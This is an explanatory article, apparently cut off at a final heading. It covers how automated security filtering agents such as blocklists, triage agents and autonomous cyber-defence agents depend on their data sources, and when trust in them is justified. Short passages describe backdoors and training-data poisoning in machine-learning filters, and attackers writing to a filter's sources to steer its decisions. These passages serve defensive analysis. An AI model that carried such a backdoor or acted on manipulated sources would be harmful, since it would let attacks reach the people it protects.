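# Trust in automated security filtering agents and in the data sources they rely on

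## What does a security filtering agent do, and what does it read before it decides?

A security filtering agent is software that blocks, holds or releases network traffic, mail or files without waiting for a person's approval. Spam filters do this for mail, firewalls for network connections and antivirus programs for files. Newer products also cut whole computers off the network, or close security alerts that would otherwise wait for an analyst. All of this software has to infer from data whether a sender is honest or a file is harmless, because it can't observe either directly. Anything it reads before it decides is a source, such as a list of bad addresses, a log, a model file or a report from another program. Even an agent with no bugs will block good mail if a list it reads contains the wrong address. Anyone who trusts the agent, in the sense of handing over the task with little control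 over how the agent does it, therefore also trusts its sources.

### The decision loop

Most filtering agents run the same short loop. When an unknown computer contacts a mail server, for example, the server at first observes only the address the connection comes from, and later perhaps the links in the message. It looks these up in its sources and turns the answers into a score. It compares the score with a threshold an administrator has set, then refuses, quarantines or delivers the message. Finally, it writes a log entry, which a person may read afterwards and the agent may read the next time the same address turns up.

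The score is often a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is 1 if a given source has an entry for the sender and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that source's weight. Suppose a filter adds 3 points if the sender is on blocklist A (a blocklist holds items to refuse), adds 2 for blocklist B, and subtracts 4 for an allowlist (items never to refuse). It quarantines mail at 3 points and refuses it at 5. A sender on both blocklists scores 5, so the filter refuses the mail. That outcome can change even if the sender does nothing different. If the operator of list B deletes its entry, the score falls to 3 and the filter quarantines the mail. If someone instead adds the sender to the allowlist, the score falls to 1 and the filter delivers the mail.

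### How a DNS blocklist lookup works

Many filters act on a single entry, without any calculation. The standard example uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. In 1997 two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began listing addresses that had sent them spam, and soon published the list through DNS so that any mail server could query it. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) puts the number of public lists at more than 700.

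*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) documents the lookup. Suppose a server receives a connection from 192.0.2.99 and checks a list named bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers in the address, appends the list's name, and queries DNS for 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If the address is listed, DNS returns an "A record", the type of record that normally holds an IP address. Here it holds only a token, by convention 127.0.0.2. That value is in a range reserved for a computer's connections to itself, so a program that mistakes it for a real address sends no stray traffic to other machines. If the address is not listed, DNS returns no record. A text record may add the reason for the listing, and the server often passes this text to the rejected sender as an error message.

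Any A record means the address is listed. Some operators combine several lists into one and encode the reason for the listing in the record's last number, such as 2 for one sublist, 4 for another, and 6 for both. According to Levine, most mail servers ignore the number and refuse connections from any listed address.

A server usually checks several lists in order. It rejects the connection at the first blocklist match, accepts it at the first allowlist match, and accepts it if no list has an entry, which is the usual case for legitimate mail. The outcome for an address on both a blocklist and an allowlist therefore depends on the order in which an administrator configured the lists. A list that its operator has emptied gives the same result as a working list with no entry for the sender. To let servers tell the two apart, Levine requires every list of this type to contain an entry for 127.0.0.2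 and none for 127.0.0.1. A server that checks both addresses can detect an emptied list, or a broken one that returns "listed" for every address on the internet.

The rule that any record means "listed" is no longer reliable. In March 2021, Spamhaus, which runs several widely used blocklists, began returning error codes in the same format. For example, 127.255.255.254 means that the query came through a public DNS server and Spamhaus has refused to answer it. Spamhaus' *Using our public mirrors?* (2021) warned that a mail server that does not recognise the codes may reject all its mail, or none.

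### Five kinds of source

Lists like these, generally called threat feeds, belong to the first kind of source, data that outsiders supply. A threat feed is a regularly updated stream of indicators, which are items such as IP addresses, domains or file fingerprints that the supplier believes to be malicious. Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, gives service providers a free feed of the IP addresses that send floods of junk traffic. More than 800 networks had signed up by the third quarter of 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026).

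The second kind of data is the network's own traffic and logs. Google's security agents use records from laptops, servers, firewalls, sign-in systems and in-house applications, according to *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026). Such records exist only if someone has turned on recording. The set-up guide for attack disruption, a Microsoft system that cuts off compromised accounts and computers, lists five mailbox events that a customer must record at a minimum, including deletions and changes to inbox rules.

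The third kind of data an agent reads is its model and configuration files. These are easy to overlook as data because they look like part of the agent. A mail server's configuration, for example, contains the names of its blocklists. Spamhaus describes an administrator who types "xen" instead of "zen", so the server queries a list that does not exist and gets no information about any sender. In a machine-learning system, the model file holds the weights.

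Allowlists and asset records, the fourth kind, identify what the agent should leave alone. Microsoft lets customers sort their computers into device groups and exempt a group from automatic containment, though it advises against exempting more than a few machines. A computer in the wrong group either loses protection or can be isolated against its owner's wishes.

The last kind of input is reports from other agents. Google has an agent in preview that reads threat intelligence, public blogs and open collections of detection rules, then writes new rules for the customer's network. Ramsey and Chakravarty say it first tests those rules against synthetic events. A mistake in a blog post could still become a working rule in a network whose administrators never saw the post.

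### From fixed rules to language models

The oldest filtering agents apply rules that a person wrote. A simple firewall checks each connection against a table of addresses and ports, then allows or drops it. A blocklist lookup does much the same with a table that someone else maintains. Guards, which governments and armed forces place between networks with different levels of secrecy, also rely heavily on fixed rules. A guard checks each file's format, labels and wording against a release policy and transfers only files that comply. Unlike a mail filter, which is meant to stop incoming attacks, a guard is mainly meant to stop secrets from leaking.

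Machine-learning filters replace handwritten weights with weights fitted to past examples of good and bad traffic. Researchers have also trained agents by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in a simulated network under attack. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most current autonomous defence agents rely on this method. The agents quickly choose a containment action or adjust a firewall rule. They are much weaker on unfamiliar networks, because the simulators assume complete information about the network, which real defenders never have, and because an agent with a fixed number of inputs needs retraining when the network changes size.

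The most worked-out design for a more capable agent is the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), which came out of a NATO research project that began in 2016. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher", while granting that existing tools already stop packets and quarantine files. The agent lives on the machine it defends, for example the computer of a military vehicle whose radio link the enemy is jamming. It has five functions:

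1. Sensing and world state identification gathers data from the machine and from the agent itself, and matches them against known patterns of trouble.
2. Planning and action selection starts when a pattern matches. A planner proposes responses, and a selector trims them to fit the agent's goals and the technical limits of the machine.
3. Collaboration and negotiation exchanges data with other agents or a command centre and settles on a joint conclusion.
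4. Action execution carries out the steps in order, monitors whether each one finished and what it did to the machine, and adjusts the plan if something went wrong.
5. Learning and knowledge improvement compares results with goals and updates what the agent knows.

A mail server's loop does not plan, check the effects of its actions or learn. But when an AICA has no time to deliberate, it falls back on simple condition-action rules, which are roughly what a firewall always uses. The design is also still well ahead of practice. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) knew of no existing agent with these capabilities when they wrote *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, and the case studies that Kott introduces include a prototype that could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action.

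Language-model agents are the newest arrivals. They read alerts, logs and mail largely as text, and they produce a verdict with written reasons.

### What acts without approval in 2026

Automated systems routinely block network-layer distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic at once to overwhelm a server. Cloudflare's systems stopped 18.2 million of these attacks in the third quarter of 2026, with no person involved in the individual decisions.

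Isolating a computer is a more serious step, and software now does this on its own too. Microsoft's attack disruption needs no manual approval even for device groups at the "Semi" automation level, although an administrator could easily take that label to mean that approval is required. In a case at the direct-selling company QNET, which Microsoft published to introduce automatic isolation, a user opened a malicious file and two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The system spent 102 seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response, started the isolation 14 seconds later, and finished it 12 seconds after that. The computer could then reach only Microsoft's security services. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a commercial agent that acts on its own to contain threats to user accounts when it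 rates them as high-confidence.

According to Microsoft's documentation, its language-model agent for alert triage closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert to be real. So it acts alone only when it decides that nothing is wrong, which is also when an analyst is least likely to check its decision.

Google's triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions" while the AI automates other decisions. TechInformed noted that Google had given no detailed criteria for when a containment step needs human approval, and no false-positive rates.

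### Wrong blocks and wrong releases

All of these agents can block harmless traffic (a wrong block, or false positive) or let hostile traffic through (a wrong release, or false negative). If the sources and scoring stay the same, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more wrong blocks.

Wrong blocks and wrong releases hurt different people. A wrong block hurts the sender and the person waiting for the message, and the sender may have no dealings with whoever runs the list. Some operators list a whole range of addresses because a few of them sent spam, so innocent senders in that range have their mail blocked too. Lewis and Sergeant acknowledge the term "collateral damage" for this and see nothing wrong with the practice as long as the operator discloses it. They treat a listing as an opinion and write that "responsibility for filter decisions remains ultimately with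 you, the postmaster". A wrong release mainly hurts the defended organisation and the people whose data it holds. It can also go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a blocked sender has a reason to complain.

Wrongly isolating a computer does more harm than wrongly blocking a message. It can lose someone a working day, or do worse if the machine runs something important. Microsoft says it keeps the threshold for isolation at 99% precision, which means that about one in a hundred isolated computers was not compromised. The figure does not measure how many compromised computers the system misses. Each isolation is temporary and an analyst can lift it early, which limits the damage. A mistake by an AICA can do even more harm. Kott accepts that the agent may break the machine it defends or delete important data, and argues that users must weigh this against the losses if the agent does nothing.

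### Why speed pushes people out of the decision

The case for filtering without human review is clearest for flood attacks. Cloudflare counted one network-layer attack every 0.44 seconds, and 96% of them ended within ten minutes, often before an analyst could have seen the alert.

With break-ins the margin is wider. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to other systems. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Ramsey and Chakravarty give 30 minutes as typical for a manual investigation, which would be too late in the average case. An analyst who only had to confirm a machine's finding within five minutes would usually be in time. Both would have been too slow in the 27-second case, as would the 128-second isolation at QNET. Speed is therefore a strong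 reason to automate the investigation, but a somewhat weaker reason to drop the final approval. Pressure for speed is growing nonetheless. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents.

Kott goes further, arguing that a person who steps in during an attack will probably make things worse. He compares this person to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car as a pedestrian steps out. The passenger is out of practice and reacts more slowly than the car. Cyber-defence suits human abilities even less than driving does, because of the volume of data and the length of events. Kott argues by analogy and gives no measurements of analysts who did intervene. The argument is most convincing for machines that no expert can reach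 in time, such as a vehicle whose link to its monitoring centre has been cut or faked by the malware.

People have a slower role. They choose the agent's goals, training data and test cases before it starts work, and they adjust its constraints while it runs. At QNET, the computer was already offline when the analyst arrived. The analyst had a full timeline of what the software had done and could let the computer back on the network.

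## What does it mean to trust such an agent, and when is that trust justified?

*Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) distinguishes trust from reliance. Someone who trusts an agent keeps little or no control over how it does the task, while someone who relies on it keeps some control, above all the power to stop it. In these terms QNET relied on its software, because a person could still undo its work, even though it had acted without permission and the analyst found the computer already cut off from the network.

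### The argument against trust

Taddeo and colleagues argue that nobody should trust AI with cybersecurity tasks, although they have no objection to using it. The argument has four steps:

1. Trusting an agent means delegating a task without controlling how the agent performs it.
2. Such trust is justified only if the person delegating can assess the agent's trustworthiness. This combines the probability that the agent will behave as expected, which people estimate from its past behaviour, with the harm if it doesn't. If the probability is too low, or nobody can estimate it, the risk is too high.
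3. For AI in cybersecurity, nobody can estimate it. A good record doesn't predict how the system will behave under a future attack, and it doesn't rule out a hidden compromise.
4. Trust in these systems is therefore unwarranted. Organisations can still delegate to them, but should keep control, which turns trust into reliance.

Most of the evidence concerns step 3. An attacker can add bad examples to the training data, craft inputs that the system misclassifies, or plant a backdoor, which changes the system's output only when a particular trigger appears. In one experiment that Taddeo and colleagues cite, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limit signs. The finished model then misread any stop sign that carried the sticker. A traffic filter with a backdoor could let through one specific attack and handle all other traffic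 correctly. Testing can't rule this out, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

Taddeo and colleagues made this argument in response to American and European authorities, which in 2019 were promoting standards meant to encourage trust in AI. They thought this would lead people to stop supervising it. A later chapter by Taddeo, *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is about how to rely on AI that is useful but does not deserve trust.

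### What a clean record proves

Passing tests is evidence that an agent has no backdoor only to the extent that the tests were likely to trigger one. Let o be the odds that the agent contains a backdoor before testing, and t the chance that the tests include the trigger. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a clean result are o × (1 − t). If the trigger is a string of characters that only the attacker knows, t is practically zero, so even a million correct decisions leave the odds almost unchanged.

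Testing an agent on randomly chosen messages can put an upper limit on its rate of ordinary errors. If it handles 3,000 such messages without a mistake, its error rate is very probably below 0.1%, because zero errors in n trials puts the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit holds only for messages like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for messages that are not like them.

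Step 3 is too strong for familiar attacks. Spam and flood filters face attackers constantly, so their records largely show how they behave under attack. Such a record is decent evidence about next week's spam, though it is no evidence about a new technique or a dormant backdoor.

Step 2 also has a gap, because an unknown probability doesn't by itself make a risk high. Risk also depends on the harm. If a filter can only hold a message for up to an hour, an error causes at most an hour's delay. Taddeo and colleagues could fairly answer that the one-hour limit is a form of control, though one that takes little effort. The harm from wrongly releasing a message has no such limit, since one message can carry malware that shuts a company down.

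Much of the argument also applies to people. An administrator with a spotless ten-year record could take a bribe tomorrow, and people's reasons can be hard to inspect. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks, on real alarms from their own workplace. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they could hardly ever justify them correctly. Software differs from people in scale, because a backdoor in a widely sold filter is in every customer's copy at once.

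### Calibrated trust and the cost of doing nothing

Research on automation mostly uses the word "trust" differently. In a much-cited 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude that is well calibrated when a person's confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do. Too much trust and too little are then both mistakes, and better information about the tool's reliability should help correct either.

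Knowing how reliable a tool is doesn't settle how often to follow it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews laboratory work in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people obeyed it at roughly those rates. With nothing else to go on, someone who always obeys a 75% alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who obeys it three times out of four, at random, is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

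The best policy also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An inequality can express Kott's point about weighing the harm an agent may do against the losses if it does nothing. Let q be the probability that a suspected intrusion is real, L the loss if nobody stops it, and H the harm of acting on a false suspicion. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, the agent should act when qL > (1 − q)H, or equivalently when q > H/(H + L). Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop loses one day of work and that failing to stop a real intruder loses a hundred. The agent should then isolate the laptop whenever q is above 1/101, or about 1%.

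The weak point is q, which the agent calculates from its sources. An attacker who can write to those sources can push q above or below the threshold. This is a different form of Taddeo and colleagues' objection.

Kott expects users to build trust gradually, by watching an agent through many events until it appears to do "the right things, for the right reasons". He wants designers to help by making the agent report what it is doing, how it decided and which inputs it used. Even years of such watching would not reveal a dormant backdoor. The report on inputs is more useful, because a person can check an input against another source.

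Dotterrer and colleagues treat the lack of trust as a problem in itself. Organisations that don't trust agents will delay using them, and so won't gain the operating experience needed to develop rules for using them well. They put much of their hope in explanations, citing a review that found explainability among the strongest influences on trust in teams of people and AI. But in a phishing experiment with 465 participants, showing the reasoning behind a decision aid's advice helped when the aid appeared as a human but not when it appeared as an AI.

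### Where the choice of words changes the deployment

Some of this disagreement is only about terms. A firm's analysts might check a sample of its mail filter's decisions every day and be able to switch the filter off. Lee and See could call this calibrated trust, while Taddeo and colleagues would call it reliance, but the firm can run the filter the same way under either term. The supervisors Kott describes, who adjust an agent's goals and limits while it runs, also keep control in Taddeo's sense.

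The two views differ once the filter has run for two years without a serious mistake. The calibrated view allows the firm to check less, because measured reliability has gone up. Taddeo and colleagues still want monitoring around the clock, because the record doesn't show how the filter will handle an attack that has not happened yet. The calibrated view seems right about wrong blocks, since senders complain and the record is fairly complete, but Taddeo and colleagues have the better case on wrong releases.

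They consider the power to stop an agent the most important control, which also conflicts with Kott's advice against stepping in during an attack. As an automatic substitute, Kott does allow the agent to switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself in exceptional cases.

The dispute also affects budgets. The controls that Taddeo and colleagues propose include in-house development, training against simulated attacks, and a monitored copy of the system. They concede that these may cost too much for average commercial products, and insist on the full set only for national security and defence. A small firm that buys a mail filter will get some of these controls at best, so by their definitions it is still partly trusting the filter.

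### Too much trust and too little

Suppose 80% of the messages a mail filter blocks are malicious and 95% of those it releases are harmless. If it blocks 100 messages and releases 1,000 in a day, it wrongly blocks 20 harmless messages and lets 50 attacks through. An analyst who trusts the filter too much never checks released mail and misses all 50 attacks. One who trusts it too little rechecks every blocked message, or turns off automatic blocking, which leaves 80 real attacks in inboxes until someone deals with them.

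Trust can also become excessive without any change in the analyst. If someone adds a hostile domain to the filter's allowlist, a larger share of the mail it releases will be hostile, but the analyst will still believe the 95% figure.

Too little trust was common among the practitioners surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). Of 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 18 agreed that automated systems can't handle detection and first analysis alone. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The paper's title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false.

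The interviews suggest that this number is easy to misread, because most of these alarms were what one interviewee called "benign triggers". The rule matched what its author intended, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, a type of database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The tool worked as designed, but it had no source that described the customer's business.

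One analyst found many network alarms unreliable because they depend on IP addresses and domains, which attackers change or others shut down. Several analysts had more trust in alarms that combined multiple sources under rules the analysts had written themselves.

Distrusting such an agent can be expensive. In 2013, thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target, which had recently installed a $1.6 million malware detector. The detector found the malware, and its alarm reached the company's security operations center (SOC) in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business, because false alarms have made users distrust the tools.

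Attitudes to language models look similar. Most of the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued the models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Over-reliance was the central concern.

### Experiments on false alarms and stated reliability

The 2023 experiment tested how false alarms affect people's judgement. Its 52 volunteers were recruited through university computing lists, the IT security office and security courses. They judged "impossible travel" alarms, which appear when one account signs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the sign-ins. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86%. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was. After one participant was excluded, the groups had 25 and 26 members.

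The median share of escalated alarms that were real was 33% in the 86% group and 80% in the 50% group (rank-biserial effect size 0.71). The median time for the whole task rose from 13.4 to 18.8 minutes (effect size 0.56). The share of real attacks that participants caught did not differ significantly.

The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33%, largely because the 86% group saw a higher proportion of false alarms. In the 50% group, a typical participant escalated about 21% of the false alarms. Someone who did the same with the 86% group's 43 false alarms and 7 real ones, and caught six of the real ones, would be right in about 40% of escalations. Only the remaining drop, from 40% to 33%, points to a change in behaviour. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

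Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021), in *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, study two further influences on trust, the type of error a tool makes (false alarms or misses) and how users learn about its reliability. In an online experiment, 510 people each received 20 emails and a phishing detector that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. All its errors were false alarms for some participants and misses for others. Some participants read the detector's exact reliability, while others learned it from feedback after each decision.

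Participants agreed with the detector less often when it raised false alarms than when it missed attacks. When the detector was 60% reliable and missed attacks, they agreed with it more often than its reliability justified, though feedback reduced this problem. Higher reliability and feedback improved accuracy, but stating the detector's reliability as a percentage did not do so on its own. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier paper on the same difference between being told how reliable a tool is and experiencing it. In live security work, feedback on a missed attack may take months to arrive or may never come.

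### What happens when analysts see an agent's verdict

The best evidence from professionals comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a trial of a Microsoft product by a Microsoft researcher. It randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, each of whom sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious:

- The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the agent.
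- Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, in a queue with the mail it had judged malicious at the front.
- The remaining 59 had the queue in that order, but didn't know that an AI had arranged it.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one attack with a "harmless" verdict, each with a plausible explanation. The analysts who saw the verdicts also read that "malicious" verdicts were 80% correct and "harmless" ones 95% correct, the exact rates in their queue.

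| Email and agent's verdict | Correct, with verdict shown | Correct, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent right | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrong (planted) | 46% | 52% | 0.568 |
| Attack, agent wrong (planted) | 54% | 83% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a mistaken "harmless" verdict missed 46% of the planted attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono finds no such effect for "malicious" verdicts and concludes that analysts did not accept them without checking. That conclusion is weakly supported because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. A rough calculation puts the true effect anywhere between 13 percentage points fewer missed errors and 25 points more.

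The analysts had some reason to place extra trust in "harmless" verdicts, since the figure they had read was true. Per queue, they correctly cleared about four more harmless emails than the control group (19 × 0.21) and missed 0.29 more attacks. That trade is worthwhile if a missed attack does less than about fourteen times as much harm as a false alarm. It was worthwhile under Bono's scoring, which gave four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email. But if one phishing message could expose an organisation to a break-in, a missed attack there probably does more than fourteen times the harm.

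Bono concludes instead that if analysts mostly agree with "harmless" verdicts anyway, the agent may as well close those emails alone, as Microsoft's product does. Analysts then find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of attacks. The time savings are a good argument for closing emails automatically. The missed attacks are a weaker argument because the control group caught 83% of them, so review can work if analysts don't see the verdict first.

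Researchers are also looking for better ways to convey an agent's confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tests one approach in simulation and leaves a 40-person experiment for future work.

### An AI assistant in a working SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed real work instead. Two of them spent about 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC) and built a language-model assistant there that looks up indicators, searches logs and drafts a report on each alert. The assistant can't change anything on the network, so it is not a filtering agent, but the records show which parts of its work people accepted.

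Six analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets (records of individual alerts) between April and July 2026. They reused all or part of its text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Of the 40 alerts the assistant called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same type of network tunnel, which is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no source for it.

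In seven cases, the assistant's draft verdict was "malicious" and the analyst changed it to "benign". No analyst changed a verdict from "benign" to "malicious". That could mean that the benign drafts were right, or that the analysts examined them less closely, as happened in Bono's trial. Banstola and colleagues did not check the verdicts independently, so their data can't show which explanation is correct.

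At first, the analysts would not accept correct results from security databases when the assistant just typed them out, and they used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, and by the end one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because analysts had also begun to customise the assistant's instructions.

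Of these studies, the one by Banstola and colleagues came closest to telling operators about the quality of an agent's sources. Analysts were told which sources the assistant could use, and the screenshots showed what each one had returned. Bono's analysts knew only the agent's overall accuracy, and the participants in the false-alarm experiment did not know even that. But a screenshot of a reputation service's page is good evidence only that the assistant looked up the address, and no evidence that the service is right about it.

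## How do the sources limit the trust an agent can deserve?

If an agent learns about a connection only through a source, it can't do better than the best decision rule based on that source's output. A larger model or longer reasoning doesn't raise this limit, because neither adds information about the connection.

### Why no rule can beat its source

Take a feed that gives the agent one of two answers about an address, "listed" or "not listed". Bayes' rule converts each answer into a probability that the connection is hostile. For a listed address:

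P(hostile | listed) = P(listed | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(listed)

All listed addresses look the same to the agent, so it has to treat them alike or pick among them at random. Its best choice is the action with the lower expected loss. As with the laptop that an agent may isolate, it should block when the probability that an address is malicious is above H/(H + L), where H is now the harm of a wrong block and L the loss from a missed attack. The same rule applies to unlisted addresses. An agent that follows the rule in both cases does as well as the feed allows, but it can do this only if it knows how often the feed is wrong, and it can do worse if it overrates the feed.

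The data processing inequality extends the argument to data that several parties handle before it reaches the agent. Let R(X) be the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve from data X, and let X′ be the result of copying, summarising or corrupting X without looking at the connection again. Then R(X′) ≥ R(X). *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a short proof. An agent that has X can do the processing itself and then apply any rule that works on X′, so it can do at least as well as an agent that has only X′. If a supplier strips the dates from its entries before sending them out, no software at the customer's end can make up for the missing information.

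A source's value depends on the decision it informs, so the amount of information it carries is a poor guide to that value. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two signals. The signal that carries more bits of information has an expected payoff of 3/8, and the other has 1/2. The richer signal is good at identifying a situation in which the choice makes no difference. Similarly, a feed that adds a country and a malware family to every entry could still be worse than a plain list for deciding what to block.

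### A worked example

Suppose a network receives 1,000,000 connections, each from a different address, and 10,000 of them (1%) are hostile. Feed A lists 40% of the hostile addresses and 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless ones. An agent that blocks every listed address blocks 4,000 hostile connections and 4,950 harmless ones, so only about 45% of its blocks are correct. It also lets the other 6,000 hostile connections through.

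We can compare rules by giving 1 penalty point for each wrong block and 10 for each missed attack. Releasing everything scores 100,000 points, and a rule with perfect knowledge would score 0. Blocking on feed A scores 64,950 (6,000 missed attacks × 10 + 4,950 wrong blocks). No program that reads only this feed can score lower, whether it is a three-line script or a language model.

The best rule depends on how much harm a missed attack does relative to a wrong block. Blocking listed addresses is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 1.24 (4,950 / 4,000). If it is above about 164, the agent should block unlisted addresses too, which means cutting the network off.

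Many organisations would add a cap, such as allowing the agent to block no more than 0.1% of harmless connections. Van Rooyen proves that the inequality still holds under such constraints, as long as they concern the agent's resulting behaviour. With feed A, the agent could meet this cap only by blocking a random fifth of the listed addresses, which would stop 800 of 10,000 attacks.

### Why rare attacks make alarms unreliable

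Even a 0.5% error rate produces many wrong blocks because it applies to 990,000 harmless connections, while the 40% applies to only 10,000 hostile ones. If only 0.1% of the connections were hostile, a feed with the same error rates would produce 400 right blocks and 4,995 wrong ones, so just 7% of the blocks would be right. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates how the rarity of attacks affects the reliability of alarms at a small computer installation. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches all 20 of those records and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its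 alarms are right. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector much more than its ability to spot attacks. This conclusion holds wherever attacks make up a tiny share of events, not only at the traffic levels he assumed.

The same arithmetic makes the agent look better at releasing connections than it is. In the worked example, 99.4% of the connections that the agent releases are harmless, but the figure would be 99% for an agent with no feed.

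*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before the response. Waiting can help only if new information arrives in the meantime, and looking up the same address repeatedly in an unchanged feed provides none.

### Independent and shared errors

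A second feed can add information. Suppose feed B has the same error rates as feed A, and their errors are independent. Within each group of addresses, harmless or hostile, a listing in A then doesn't change the chance of a listing in B. If the agent blocks only addresses that both feeds list, it blocks 1,600 hostile addresses (0.4 × 0.4 × 10,000) and about 25 harmless ones (0.005 × 0.005 × 990,000).

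| Rule | Hostile blocked | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks that are right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| Block if A lists it | 4,000 | 4,950 | 45% | 64,950 |
| Block if A and B both list it | 1,600 | 25 | 98% | 84,025 |
| Block if A or B lists it | 6,400 | 9,875 | 39% | 45,875 |
| Block if A and a copy of A both list it | 4,000 | 4,950 | 45% | 64,950 |

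Requiring both feeds makes each block far more reliable, but coverage falls from 40% to 16%. At these levels of harm from missed attacks and wrong blocks, the network is worse off than with feed A alone, even though nearly all the agent's blocks are right. Requiring both is better only if a missed attack does less harm than about two wrong blocks.

If the second feed copies the first, the agent gains nothing, as the last row shows. Partial copying is nearly as bad. Suppose 20% of each feed's wrong entries come from a common supplier and the rest are independent. The two feeds then have about 1,006 wrong entries in common instead of 25, and the percentage of blocks that are correct falls from 98% to 61%.

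An administrator often knows roughly how good each feed is but not how their errors are related. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that when this relationship is unknown and there are two possible states (hostile or harmless) and two actions (block or release), the rule with the best worst-case guarantee is to use the single best source and ignore the others. In the example above, suppose A and B list entirely different hostile addresses but the same harmless ones. An agent that requires both listings then blocks no attacks and 4,950 harmless connections, for a loss of 104,950, which is more than with no filter. Blocking every address that either feed lists has a worst-case loss of 69,900, which occurs when the feeds overlap completely on hostile addresses and not at all on harmless ones. Using feed A alone gives a loss of 64,950 however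 the two feeds are related.

That guarantee is too cautious if someone can measure the overlap between the feeds, which is often possible. It also changes once the agent has a third action, such as holding a message in quarantine. De Oliveira and colleagues show that the agent should then treat each step up, from release to hold and from hold to refuse, as a separate decision with its own best source. For example, a feed C might list only 10% of hostile addresses but almost no harmless ones (0.01%). Under a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which Rauh and colleagues restate, one feed is better than another for every purpose only if the other is a noisy version of it. That isn't true of A and C in either direction, so a mail filter might sensibly use A to decide what to hold and C to decide what to refuse. With three actions, two sources are always enough for the best guarantee,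 however many feeds the organisation buys.

### One hundred chosen addresses

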